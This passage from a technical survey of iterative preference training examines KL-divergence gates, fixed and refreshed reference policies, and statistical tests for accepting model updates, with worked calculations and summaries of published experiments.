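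### Worse policies within the limit

The methods in this section don't establish whether the new policy is better than the old one. DPPO uses the sign of the advantage to determine an update's direction, but none of the methods scores fresh responses from the updated policy before keeping the update.

In two experiments in *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use a Python tool and kept the KL gate on while changing other parts of the method. In one, they continued training a partly trained model with the loss averaged over all tokens in the batch, which gives long responses more weight. After about 150 updates, the average response had grown from 2,573 to 3,947 tokens, the share of responses that reached the length limit had risen from 18.8 to 45.3 per cent, and tool calls per response had fallen from 3.87 to 2.18. In the other, the policy learned only from successful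 responses. It stopped using the tool and reached an average accuracy of 9.8 per cent, compared with 36.2 per cent for the standard method.

Every response that contributed to these updates had passed the KL test. In the experiment with longer responses, the training reward fell only from 0.430 to 0.403, so a developer who watched only the KL divergence and the reward could easily have missed the damage.

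## Choosing the reference policy across rounds

The gate at the end of a round measures the candidate's KL divergence from a reference policy. Developers can use the original model, from before preference training, as the reference in every round, or they can switch the reference to the new incumbent after each accepted round. Keeping the original model limits the total change, but it can stop the policy from improving. Switching to the incumbent lets training continue, without limiting the total change over many rounds.

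The same choice arises during training, because the KL penalty and the DPO loss both contain a reference policy. Most of the experiments below changed that reference, not the one used by a gate.

### How small rounds add up

Suppose a policy outputs a single number drawn from a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The KL divergence between two such policies depends only on their means:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2}{2}$$

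If each round raises the mean by 0.1, each candidate is 0.005 nats from its incumbent. After ten rounds, the mean has risen by 1 and the policy is 0.5 nats from where it started, ten times the sum of the individual steps (0.05 nats).

A gate that limits KL from the incumbent to 0.01 nats would accept all ten candidates. If the same limit applied to KL from the original model, the gate would accept the first candidate and reject the second, which is 0.02 nats from the original.

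In this example, $K$ equal rounds in one direction produce $K^2$ times the divergence of a single round. As with the training steps in the previous section, the total is only about $K$ times as large if the directions are unrelated. But preference training often pushes the policy in the same direction for many rounds. If judges consistently prefer longer answers, for example, each round can make the answers a little longer.

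### The regularised optimum and its iteration

The KL penalty in training adds up in a similar way. To find the best policy for a single prompt under the RLHF objective, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \ln(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)) + \beta \ln Z$. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

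$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \ln Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimum is therefore the reference policy multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled to sum to 1.

Now suppose every round uses the same reward, finds the exact optimum and makes it the next reference. Each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, so after $K$ rounds

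$$\pi_K(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{K r(y)/\beta} = \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/(\beta/K)}$$

Running $K$ rounds with a refreshed reference gives the same result as a single round with a penalty weight of $\beta/K$. In the earlier example with two equally likely answers, a reward difference of 0.04 and $\beta = 0.1$, one round gives probabilities of about 0.6 and 0.4. Ten rounds with a refreshed reference give 0.98 and 0.02, the same as one round with $\beta = 0.01$. Over those ten rounds, the divergence from the original model rises from 0.020 nats after the first round to 0.60 after the last. With a fixed reference, the optimum stays at 0.6 and 0.4 however many rounds the developers run.

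If developers retrain the reward model each round, the exponent becomes the sum of the rewards from all rounds divided by $\beta$. An error shared by every reward model then grows as fast as the true reward. Independent errors partly cancel, so over ten rounds their sum is typically about three times the error of one round, while the true reward is added ten times.

The formula also shows that a response with zero probability under the original model keeps zero probability in every later round, even if developers refresh the reference. In *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) distinguish such responses from correct ones that are merely rare. If the reference produces a correct response with probability $p$, developers need on the order of $1/p$ samples to learn from it. A round that raises $p$ from 0.001 to 0.01 cuts that number from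 about 1,000 to 100 for the next round, provided the new policy generates the samples.

### When a fixed reference holds training back

With a fixed reference, the penalty eventually offsets the better answer's advantage in reward, and the policy stops moving. In the two-answer example, this happens when the probabilities reach 0.6 and 0.4, where the penalty offsets the first answer's reward advantage of $0.1 \ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.04$. Replacing the reference with the current policy resets the penalty to zero, so the policy can move again.

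ProRL, a 2025 method for long reinforcement learning runs, uses such resets. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated with newer methods), standard training with verifiable rewards stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL divergence dominates the objective. ProRL's penalty multiplies each sampled token's gradient by $\beta(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi - 1)$. This factor is zero right after a reset and reaches $9\beta$ for a token whose probability has fallen to a tenth of its reference value.

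*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes periodically replacing the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy and reinitialising the optimiser's state, which includes its running averages of past gradients. The developers keep the KL penalty between resets because it helps to preserve variety in the output.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a less obvious reason to reset. It proves that ordinary policy-gradient training can make the best response extremely rare while the average reward rises. This can happen with exact gradients and with a KL penalty of any strength towards the original model.

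A small example shows how this can start. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.15, and a slightly worse one has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 0.7. Fifteen others each have a reward of 0 and a probability of 0.01. The gradient for each response's logit is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. This gradient is 0.084 for the slightly worse response and 0.033 for the best one. A step with a learning rate of 1 raises the average reward from 0.780 to 0.789 but lowers the best response's probability from 0.150 to 0.146.

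In the worst case that Huang and colleagues construct, the best response starts with a probability of at least one in six but becomes exponentially rare during training, which then takes exponentially many steps to recover. A penalty towards the original model doesn't help, because any penalty weak enough to permit a near-optimal policy also permits this drop in probability. Their alternative uses a strong penalty towards a recent policy and resets the reference regularly. Each stage then makes a small improvement without making the best response exponentially rare.

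*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) bounds the error in each round of DPO on fresh samples. The bound depends on the previous policy's coverage, which measures how well that policy's samples represent good responses.

Huang and colleagues prove the collapse only for one artificial prompt and conjecture that it persists in practical training. They also treat the reward as the true goal. When the reward comes from a reward model, resets also let the policy keep moving towards that model's errors.

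### A direct comparison in mathematics

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, compared the two choices over three rounds of DPO. They trained Gemma-1.1-it-7B to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. Each preference pair consisted of a solution with the right final answer and one with a wrong answer, so the labels did not come from human judgements. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of problems:

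| Reference | KL coefficient | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before DPO | – | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| Fixed | 0.1 | 79.9% | 48.0% |
| Refreshed each round | 0.01 | 81.7% | 50.1% |
| Refreshed each round | 0.1 | 83.9% | 51.2% |
| Refreshed each round | 0.5 | 82.8% | 49.7% |

At the same coefficient, the refreshed reference scored 4.0 points higher on GSM8K and 3.2 points higher on MATH. A weaker total penalty could explain some of this gain but is unlikely to explain all of it. By the formula above, three exact rounds at 0.1 equal one round at 0.033, and the researchers didn't test a fixed reference with a coefficient that low. But three refreshed rounds at 0.5, which equal one at 0.167, still scored higher than the fixed run despite a stronger total penalty. The formula is only a rough guide here, because real training stops well before the exact optimum.

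The lowest coefficient produced the largest gain in the first round but smaller gains later. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety, because a policy that keeps giving similar solutions provides less informative pairs for the next round. They reduced this effect by drawing 20 solutions per problem from the current model and 10 from the previous one. Without this mixture, accuracy on MATH fell from 51.2 to 49.5 per cent.

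The researchers suspect that refreshing the reference worked because the reward is more accurate in mathematics than in general chat. Earlier chatbot projects kept the original model as the reference, and their models still improved over successive rounds. The tests covered only mathematics, so they don't show whether the model trained with a refreshed reference lost more of its other abilities, which is the main risk of removing the fixed reference.

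### References that move gradually

Developers can also move the reference part of the way towards the current policy. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) introduces TR-DPO, which updates the reference during DPO training. A hard update replaces the reference after a fixed number of steps. A soft update moves its weights slightly at every step:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

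where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. If the weights move at a constant rate, the reference settles at a distance of $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ steps behind them. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it trails by 99 steps. This controls how far the policy runs ahead of the reference, but both can move indefinitely far from the original model.

In the TR-DPO experiments, ordinary DPO raised the probability of responses unlike those in its training data, whereas TR-DPO lowered it and raised the probability of the preferred responses. A moving reference can therefore reduce one symptom of over-optimisation within a single dataset.

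Over several rounds, however, a refreshed reference can carry forward mistakes from earlier rounds. Fu and Xue (2026) tested this in *TPMM-DPO* by training Llama3.2-3B on prompts about helpfulness for three rounds. After each round, a reward model labelled preferences between new responses, and the researchers reversed a random share of the labels. Instead of using the latest policy as the reference, their method, TPMM-DPO, uses a weighted average of the parameters of all models so far, including the starting model. It learns how much weight to give each model from preference data.

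The next table shows how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's:

| Labels reversed | Latest policy as reference: round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Merged reference: round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

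Refreshing the reference led to steady gains when the labels were accurate. When 10 per cent of the labels were reversed, the model was 1.8 points worse after the third round than after the second. That drop could be sampling error, since the test set had 1,000 prompts, but the win rate on prompts from a different dataset fell from 57.4 to 51.1 per cent. When 70 per cent were reversed, most labels favoured the worse response, and each round made the model worse.

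The merged reference gave a better final model at every noise level, but it couldn't keep training from failing when half or more of the labels were wrong. It also added 6.9 points with accurate labels, so protection from noise can't be its only benefit. At 10 per cent noise, a simple average of the models reached 63.7 per cent, between the results for the latest policy and the learned weights. Fu and Xue didn't test iterative DPO with the original model as a fixed reference, so the experiment doesn't show whether a merged reference works better than that simpler choice.

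### Whether traits grow from round to round

If errors carry forward, a small unwanted trait might grow with each round. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models a trait such as sycophancy, misanthropy or superstitious optimism and then training each new model on its predecessor's outputs. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a run as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score rose at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait.

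In most supervised training, the traits stayed at the same level or faded. When models trained on documents written by their predecessors, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification. Where amplification did occur, small changes in the setup could prevent it. In one chat setting, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples of it, but almost disappeared by the sixth cycle when the first model had trained on 26.

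The main exception was DPO in which each cycle continued from the last checkpoint and used it as the reference. The preferred responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. Superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive tone grew over successive cycles and became extreme in some runs. When the researchers restarted every cycle from the initial model, amplification mostly disappeared. It remained only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and even then it stopped after the second cycle.

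This doesn't isolate the effect of the reference, because restarting changed the starting weights as well. A fixed reference wouldn't prevent amplification if training reached the exact optimum of the DPO loss. Suppose the latest model's odds of giving a superstitious answer rather than an ordinary one are twice the initial model's. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the initial model as the reference, the optimum multiplies the initial model's odds by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. Short training runs stop long before that point, so the starting weights probably explain much of the difference.

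The labels also always favoured the latest model, whereas real users might stop preferring a trait once it became extreme. The experiment therefore shows the risk of consistently biased judgements, as in the normal-distribution example, where every round pushes in the same direction.

### What convergence proofs assume

Several theoretical papers claim that repeated rounds converge. The claim often relies on a contraction, meaning that each round reduces some distance from a target by at least a fixed proportion. Whether such a result is useful depends on the distance and the target.

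*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) analyses a method that trains a model to prefer expert responses over its own. If each round finds the exact optimum and $\beta$ is at least 1, the KL divergence of the expert policy from the model falls by at least a fraction $1/\beta$ each round. With $\beta = 2$, it at least halves. The push towards the expert policy weakens as the model approaches it and vanishes when they match.

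They also describe iterative DPO with a refreshed reference as a contraction, this time towards the policy proportional to $e^r$. Their analysis assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and that the algorithm has access to the true preference probabilities. Even under these assumptions, their update formula doesn't converge to this target. Suppose two answers start with equal probability, their rewards differ by 1, and $\beta = 4$. The target gives the better answer a probability of 73 per cent. The policy reaches that probability after four rounds, but it reaches 88 per cent after eight and continues towards 100, because every round applies the same reward again.

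Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove a contraction for models that judge their own responses. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives a response. With a KL coefficient of 1, each round, if optimized exactly, squares the probabilities and rescales them. Starting from 0.6 and 0.4, the more likely answer rises to 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.96, whether or not it is correct. The proof therefore establishes that the model becomes more consistent with its initial preference. To conclude that the answers are improving, developers need separate evidence that the more likely answers are usually better.

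### Llama 2's lost rhymes

Meta's Llama 2, developed in 2023, is an early example of a model regressing between rounds. Up to the fourth version, Meta used rejection sampling, in which the model generated several responses to each prompt and the next model trained on the one a reward model scored highest. The third version trained only on the second version's samples. It was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems, although the models were improving overall.

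For later versions, the team added the best samples from all previous rounds to the training data. It reported that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but gave no figures. The team had noticed the problem by reading outputs and didn't establish its cause.

The repair changed the training data rather than a KL reference, but it shows another use for old policies, whose responses can preserve abilities that the latest policy has begun to lose. Xiong and colleagues similarly mixed current and previous samples, although they did so to maintain variety.

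### Using two limits

A gate can measure from both policies at once. Let $\pi_{\mathrm{anchor}}$ be a fixed policy, such as the original model. The gate then requires

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{cand}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{inc}}) \le \delta_{\mathrm{round}} \quad\text{and}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{cand}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{anchor}}) \le \delta_{\mathrm{total}}$$

The limit per round keeps the candidate close to the policy that generated the latest data, where a reward model trained on that data is more reliable. The total limit restricts the gradual drift that a refreshed reference allows. In the normal distribution example, suppose $\delta_{\mathrm{round}}$ is 0.005 nats and $\delta_{\mathrm{total}}$ is 0.125 nats. The gate accepts five shifts of 0.1 and rejects the sixth, which would take the policy 0.18 nats from the anchor. The gate can still accept a candidate that moves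 back toward the anchor.

INPO, an algorithm for iterative preference training, uses penalties in a similar way. As Li and colleagues show, its update depends on both a fixed reference and the last policy. To see the effect, give the original policy a penalty weight of $\beta_0$ and the incumbent a weight of $\beta_1$, and keep the reward the same in every round. (INPO itself uses the probability of beating the current policy, which changes as the policy does.) The optimum of each round is

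$$\pi_{k+1} \propto \pi_0^{\,\beta_0/(\beta_0+\beta_1)}\; \pi_k^{\,\beta_1/(\beta_0+\beta_1)}\; e^{r/(\beta_0+\beta_1)}$$

Repeating this leads to $\pi_0 e^{r/\beta_0}$, the optimum with the fixed penalty alone. The second penalty affects only how fast the policy gets there. In the two-answer example with a reward difference of 0.04, let $\beta_0 = 0.02$ and $\beta_1 = 0.08$. The first round again gives the better answer a probability of 0.6. This rises to 0.86 after ten rounds and never exceeds 0.88. With only the refreshed penalty, at the same combined weight of 0.1, the probability reaches 0.98 after ten rounds and continues towards 1.

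Two penalties still let the policy move further when the reward is larger, whereas the two limits apply at any reward scale. None of the experiments described here compares a two-limit gate with either limit alone, so its only support is the arithmetic and the separate results for fixed and refreshed references.

Once the policy reaches the total KL limit, further improvement may require a new anchor. The full limit then applies again, measured from the new anchor. In the normal-distribution example, a second limit of 0.125 nats lets the policy end 0.5 nats from the original model, four times the first limit. Developers should therefore test a new anchor more broadly than an ordinary candidate, including on abilities that recent rounds did not train, and keep the old anchor in case a regression appears later.

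## Requiring a minimum score improvement

A candidate can stay within every KL limit and still be worse than the incumbent, so a gate also has to compare their scores. Developers measure those scores on a limited number of prompts or games, so luck affects the results. Raising the improvement threshold rejects more candidates that were only lucky, but also more that are slightly better. The same threshold can be strict or almost meaningless, depending on how much test data supports each decision and how many candidates the developers try.

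### AlphaGo Zero's 55 per cent rule

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes one of the best-known improvement thresholds, used in training AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that learned Go by playing against itself. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best network so far. The new network began generating the training games only if it won more than 55 per cent of these. DeepMind chose the margin to avoid selecting networks on noise alone.

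If the games are independent, the binomial distribution gives the chance that a new network passes:

| True win rate | Chance of winning at least 221 of 400 games |
|---|---|
| 48% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 52% | 11% |
| 55% | 48% |
| 60% | 98% |

A candidate that is only as strong as the current player rarely passes a single test, but training produces many candidates. If twenty such candidates take the test, the chance that at least one passes is about a third. These false passes do little harm, because a clearly worse player almost never wins 221 games.

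The rule is much more likely to make the opposite mistake and reject a better player. It rejects a player with a true win rate of 52 per cent about nine times in ten. DeepMind would have needed about 3,900 games per test to accept such a player 80 per cent of the time while accepting an equal player only 5 per cent of the time. Rejections did AlphaGo Zero little harm, because training continued from the latest weights and the test only determined which network generated games. Its successor, AlphaZero, dropped the rule. A gate with rollback also discards the rejected update's training.

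The 55 per cent threshold both protects against noise and sets the smallest improvement that counts. With 40,000 games, noise would hardly matter, but the rule would still reject a player whose true win rate is 54 per cent.

### Accepting on a lower confidence bound

A lower confidence bound separates the two jobs. Let $\hat{g}$ be the measured gain, $s$ its standard error and $\alpha$ the chance of error that the developers will tolerate. The gate accepts the candidate if

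$$\hat{g} - z_{\alpha}\, s \ge \tau$$

where $z_{\alpha}$ is 1.645 for $\alpha = 0.05$. The threshold $\tau$ now only has to express the smallest gain worth having. If the measured gain is 1.5 points and the standard error is 0.4, the lower bound is 0.84 points. The candidate passes with $\tau = 0.5$ and fails with $\tau = 1$. More test data shrinks $s$, so a real improvement above $\tau$ eventually passes.

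Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built a reinforcement learning algorithm around such a test. The user chooses a minimum performance, such as that of the current policy, and a value of $\alpha$. The algorithm has three steps:

1. It puts a fifth of the recorded episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. It searches for the policy with the best predicted performance on the training set, among those it expects to pass the test.
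3. It computes a lower confidence bound for that one policy on the test set. If the bound reaches the minimum, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The algorithm needs a separate test set to keep its chance of error at $\alpha$. It tests a single policy on data that played no part in choosing it. If it instead tested two bad policies on the same data and returned either one that passed, its chance of error could be as high as $2\alpha$, and a real search considers far more than two policies.

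The episodes come from older policies, so the algorithm must weight them by probability ratios. This works poorly for long responses, as in the earlier example of 1,000 tokens. Language model developers can usually avoid the problem by generating new responses from the candidate, because a bad response in an offline test doesn't reach a user.

Thomas and colleagues compared three ways to compute the bound. A concentration inequality assumes only that the data fall within known limits, but it needs the most episodes. Student's t-test assumes that the average is normally distributed, and a bootstrap estimates the distribution by resampling the data. On Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, the method found a better policy from 900 episodes when it used the concentration inequality. Across the experiments, the bootstrap could do so with as few as 50. Kakade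 and Langford's conservative policy iteration needed too many episodes to fit on the researchers' plot, even to make one change on a small grid task.

The algorithm can also run repeatedly, and the risk of error then accumulates. The original paper bounded the chance of at least one bad policy over $k$ rounds by $2\alpha$. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to $k\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the corrected bound reaches 100 per cent after 20 rounds, so it no longer guarantees anything about the whole run.

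To keep the guarantee valid in each round, the repeated algorithm empties its test set each time it accepts a policy. The researchers recommend a variant that keeps the old test data, because they expect the benefit of a larger test set to outweigh the small bias. They tested this variant on three small problems with an allowed error rate of 5 per cent. It wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6 per cent of the time on Mountain Car and never on the other two. The experiments kept the minimum fixed at the starting policy's estimated performance, so a later policy could lose some of the gains from earlier rounds and still pass the confidence test.

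The choice of baseline also matters when *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to a planner for self-driving vehicles. The gate accepts a new policy if the lower bound on its performance exceeds an estimate of the current policy's performance. This allows for noise in the candidate's score but treats the current policy's score as exact. If that estimate is too low, a worse candidate can pass more easily than the stated confidence suggests.

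A test of the whole policy accepts or rejects all of its changes together. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead let a policy for assigning treatments abstain on cases where near-optimal policies disagree. They apply this to safe policy improvement and use the 2015 algorithm as a benchmark. Developers of a language model could similarly keep the incumbent for some kinds of prompt, but they would have to serve both models.

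### A high-confidence test in RLHF

The method in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* belongs to a wider class called Seldonian algorithms, which let the user specify an undesirable outcome and limit the probability of returning a model that produces it. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes requiring better performance with high probability as a special case.

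In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) use the framework to limit harmful responses. They train a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harmfulness. Reinforcement learning then maximises the reward while keeping a pessimistic estimate of the average cost below a limit $c$. They make the estimate extra pessimistic because training evaluates many policies on the same prompts, which makes the final policy look safer than it is.

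The finished candidate then answers $m$ prompts that the developers kept out of training. It passes if

$$\bar{C} + t_{\alpha}\,\frac{s_C}{\sqrt{m}} \le c$$

where $\bar{C}$ and $s_C$ are the mean and standard deviation of its costs and $t_{\alpha}$ comes from Student's t-distribution. For example, let the mean be −0.1, the standard deviation 3, the limit 0 and $\alpha = 0.1$. With 1,000 prompts, the upper bound is 0.02 and the candidate fails. With 4,000 prompts, the bound is −0.04 and the same candidate passes.

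This sets an upper limit on harm but doesn't require the new model to improve on the old one. A gate could use the same calculation to test for improvement by replacing each cost with the difference between the two models' scores. If a candidate fails, the algorithm returns no model, and the proof defines that outcome as safe. Developers who then fall back on the old model still need evidence that it is acceptable.

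To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and $\alpha = 0.1$. None returned a model whose average cost exceeded the limit on a large held-out set. But because every candidate passed the safety test, the trials show only that the training method usually produced models below the limit, not how well the test detects a model above it.

A second experiment compared the method with Safe RLHF, which uses a cost constraint without the pessimistic margin or the final test. On Llama3.2-3B, the new method stayed within all five limits tested, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest. The experiment ran only one trial per limit. The models trained with the new method were within the limits anyway, so the pessimistic training probably explains the difference better than the final test does.

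The guarantee covers only the cost model's average output on prompts like those in the test. The limit itself is also a problem, because Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which depends only on differences between costs. Adding 5 to every cost would leave the loss unchanged but could turn a pass into a failure. Safe RLHF includes extra loss terms that push harmful and harmless responses to opposite sides of zero, but Chittepu and colleagues leave them out. Comparing a candidate with the incumbent avoids this problem, because a constant added to both scores cancels.

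### Comparing models on the same prompts

In a paired comparison, both models answer the same prompts, and the gate uses the difference between their scores on each one. If a task has right and wrong answers, prompts that both models solve or both fail contribute nothing to the measured gain. The gain depends on the number of wins, where only the candidate succeeds, and losses, where only the incumbent does.

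Let $d$ be the share of prompts on which exactly one model succeeds and $g$ the candidate's true gain in accuracy. For a small gain, the variance of the difference on one prompt is close to $d$. To accept an equal candidate at most 5 per cent of the time and a candidate with gain $g$ 80 per cent of the time, the gate needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\, d}{g^2} \approx \frac{6.2\,d}{g^2}$$

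prompts. With models that disagree on 10 per cent of prompts, a one-point gain means 5.5 per cent wins and 4.5 per cent losses. The formula gives $6.2 \times 0.1/0.01^2$, or about 6,200 prompts. With only 2,700 prompts, a candidate that was truly one point better would fail about half the time.

Pairing still greatly reduces the number of prompts needed. If two models with accuracies of 70 and 71 per cent answered different prompts, the same reliability would take about 26,000 prompts per model. Variation in difficulty between prompts would also add noise that pairing removes.

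Pairing does not remove the randomness of sampling. If a model solves a problem half the time, two of its responses to that problem will differ in correctness half the time. Developers can reduce this noise by averaging several responses per prompt, but extra responses don't replace a wider range of prompts.

Smaller updates can also require more prompts to test. If a smaller update halves both the gain and the disagreement, $d/g^2$ doubles, and so does the number of prompts needed to detect the improvement. Splitting one large update into ten small ones would therefore require about ten times as many prompts for each decision, and a hundred times as many in total if every decision used fresh data. A tight KL limit can make each candidate so similar to the incumbent that detecting a difference takes more prompts than is practical.

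### Why selected gains shrink

Choosing the best of several noisy scores favours candidates that were lucky on the test. Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. If a candidate and the incumbent get different results on 10 per cent of 500 prompts, the standard error of the paired gain is 1.4 points. If eight candidates are all exactly as good as the incumbent and their errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will appear about 2 points better on average.

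The effect also applies when some candidates are better. Suppose their true gains vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, measurement errors have the same standard deviation, and both follow normal distributions. On average, half of any measured gain is measurement error, so a candidate with a measured gain of 3 points has an expected true gain of 1.5 points.

*Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes SELFWRITE, a method in which a language model examines its own answers and activations and writes programs that edit its weights directly, without gradient descent or preference training. Each generation produces eight candidates, and a gate scores them on the same 500 mathematics problems, with four answers per problem. The gate merges the candidate with the largest gain over the current model if that gain is above zero.

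Over five generations, Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy on the gate's problems rose from 73.95 to 76.45 per cent, a gain of 2.50 points. On 500 problems not used in the process, accuracy rose from 76.30 to 77.75 per cent, a gain of 1.45 points, or only 58 per cent of the gain on the gate's problems.

Some of the accepted edits had very little support. The successive gains were 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 points, and the fifth generation produced no improvement. The gate scored 2,000 answers per candidate, so the 0.10-point gain was only two more correct answers, and that edit was the best of eight attempts. A gate that used a lower confidence bound on the gain would almost certainly have rejected it.

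Zhang and Li report no confidence interval for the held-out gain of 1.45 points, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. The difference between the two gains could also be partly chance, because the problem sets are small and there was only one run. But the difference is in the direction the optimiser's curse predicts. The gate reused its 500 problems in every generation, and although the model never received the problems themselves, it did receive the scores of earlier edits and how many problems each had fixed or broken.

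Scores alone can reveal enough to overfit a hidden test set, as Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrate in *The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions*. Suppose someone submits 100 sets of random answers to 500 yes-or-no questions, keeps the sets that score above half, and takes a majority vote for each question. The vote will score about 60 per cent on those 500 questions but 50 per cent on new ones, because the answers are still random. A training process that keeps whichever changes score well can overfit in the same way without anyone intending it.

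Reusing a recorded score can also make a gate too strict. Suppose the incumbent's recorded score is 2 points too high. If the gate keeps that score and tests the next candidate on new prompts, a candidate that is actually 1 point better than the incumbent will appear 1 point worse on average. Developers can prevent this by retesting the incumbent alongside each candidate.

### Fresh prompts and the Ladder

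The simplest remedy is to use a new test set for every decision. Developers can use one set to choose the best of several candidates and a second to decide whether the winner replaces the current policy. The winner's score on the first set will still be inflated, but its score on the second won't be, because the second set had no influence on the choice. But at 6,200 prompts per decision, twenty rounds would use 124,000 prompts. That may be practical for mathematics problems with automatic scoring, but much less so for human comparisons.

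Fresh prompts also don't stop the risk of a false acceptance from growing with the number of decisions. To keep the chance of any false acceptance over twenty rounds below 5 per cent, developers can limit the chance in each round to 0.25 per cent. In the example with 10 per cent disagreement, this raises the number of prompts needed per round from 6,200 to about 13,300.

Blum and Hardt propose a rule called the Ladder for leaderboards that have to reuse a test set. If a new submission beats the current best score by more than a fixed step, the Ladder rounds the new score to a multiple of that step and reports it as the new best. Otherwise it reports the old best score. With a best score of 70 per cent and a step of 1 point, a submission at 70.6 per cent leaves the best score at 70, and its developer doesn't learn its score. A submission at 71.3 per cent raises the best score to 71. A version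 without a fixed step sets the required margin from the variation in paired differences between the new submission and the previous best, much like a test based on the standard error.

The Ladder therefore limits how much developers learn about the test set as well as which submissions they accept. Blum and Hardt prove that its error in estimating the best true score grows only slowly with the number of submissions $k$. For $n$ test questions and a suitable step, the error is at most on the order of

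$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

Leaving out the constant factor, this bound is 26 percentage points for 20 submissions and 500 questions. A worst-case bound that large can't support a threshold of one or two points, although the rule may work much better in practice. Unlike the Ladder, SELFWRITE accepted any positive gain and returned detailed scores to the model writing the next edit.

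### Penalising losses

An average gain treats a new success and a new failure as equally important. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, argue that breaking something the system already does well should count for more. SAGE compares the current and proposed versions on the same items and counts wins $w$ and losses $\ell$. It accepts a change only if it passes three tests:

- The weighted gain $w - \lambda\ell$ is positive, where $\lambda \ge 1$ is the weight on a loss.
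- The losses make up no more than a chosen share of the items that the current version solves.
- The wins are too numerous to be a plausible result of chance.

SAGE's third test assumes that wins and weighted losses exactly balance, which would make a share $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of the disagreements wins. The p-value is the probability of at least $w$ wins among $w+\ell$ disagreements under that assumption, and it must be below a chosen level. (The paper's formula counts only results with more than $w$ wins, but its worked cases require "at least $w$".) With $\lambda = 1$, this is McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results.

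| Wins | Losses | p-value with $\lambda = 1$ | p-value with $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| 15 | 3 | 0.004 | 0.10 |

At a significance level of 0.05, a gate that counts each loss twice accepts an update with eight wins and no losses but rejects one with fifteen wins and three losses, even though the second update has the larger net gain.

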